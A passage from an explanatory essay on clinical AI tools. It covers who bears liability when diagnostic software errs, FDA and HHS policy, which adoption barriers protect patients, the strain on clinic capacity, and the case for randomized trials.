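The doctor's hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, and perhaps for choosing or maintaining the software badly. Claims against the developer are harder to predict, partly because courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The developer's program avoids regulation under the FDA's fourth condition because a doctor is supposed to judge the recommendation for herself, and the developer can make the same argument in court. Anthropic's current policy likewise makes the qualified person responsible for the final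 advice.

Buyers of the software have told federal officials about this problem. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on HHS RFI to Increase AI Adoption* (2026), health systems face unresolved questions about liability and indemnification (who agrees to cover whose losses) for AI tools that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. Avoiding FDA review can therefore make liability a bigger obstacle, even as it removes a regulatory one, because a hospital's lawyers don't have the agency's assessment to rely on.

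Patients who ask a chatbot directly have the least recourse. Epstein Becker Green notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers, and that only a contract governs their relationship with users. That contract doesn't create the professional duties a doctor owes a patient.

### Which barriers are worth keeping

In December 2025, HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care (HHS, 2025). The replies named barriers missing from Amodei's list. Clinicians at a discussion held by the SBA's Office of Advocacy complained of unreliable data, too little training and costs they could not fully recover. The medical schools' association also raised uncertain payment and an unclear return on investment. If Claude spots an infection early, the patient benefits and her insurer may save money, but the clinic that bought the software may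 earn nothing extra.

They disagreed about what the government should change. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) calls regulatory uncertainty a significant barrier to innovation. EPIC (2026) wants to add requirements that protect people from opaque and unaccountable systems. Anthropic focuses more on data infrastructure. Deans reports that at the HLTH conference in November, Mohiuddin argued for connecting clinical and insurance data so that an assistant could tell a patient which clinician to see and what the visit would cost.

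Some of the friction protects patients. An abusive partner could learn about a pregnancy from a woman's records, so HealthEx is right to ask for identification. Some of the 16 prompts that annoyed evestel may have been requests for permission to share particular kinds of data. A hospital's security review takes months partly because it holds records on people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. But nobody is safer when a primary care doctor's system can't export its results, or when a hospital and a developer can't work out who would pay for an error.

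Christina Farr, who interviewed Mohiuddin, asked what happens when chatbots send more people to clinics that already have long waits. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the AI would send 170 people for a test, and 90 of them would turn out to have a virus. Laboratories could probably handle the cultures. But if each patient also needed an appointment, those 90 could delay care for sicker patients. Connecting Claude to more records would then make the queue longer unless it also reduced false alarms.

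The best argument for going slowly is the lack of evidence that patients benefit. The large Kenyan trial did not confirm a reduction in treatment failures, and most other results come from written cases or measurements of speed. A hospital that waits for better evidence is treating the tool as it would a new drug. But doctors will go on missing infections in the meantime, and researchers can't test a tool in ordinary care until a clinic has installed it.

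This is a good reason to fix the underlying infrastructure first, even for people who doubt Amodei's larger claims. Elation could offer a diagnostic tool to a random half of its clinics and give it to the rest a year later. It could then compare how many patients in each group went to hospital with an infection their doctor had called viral.
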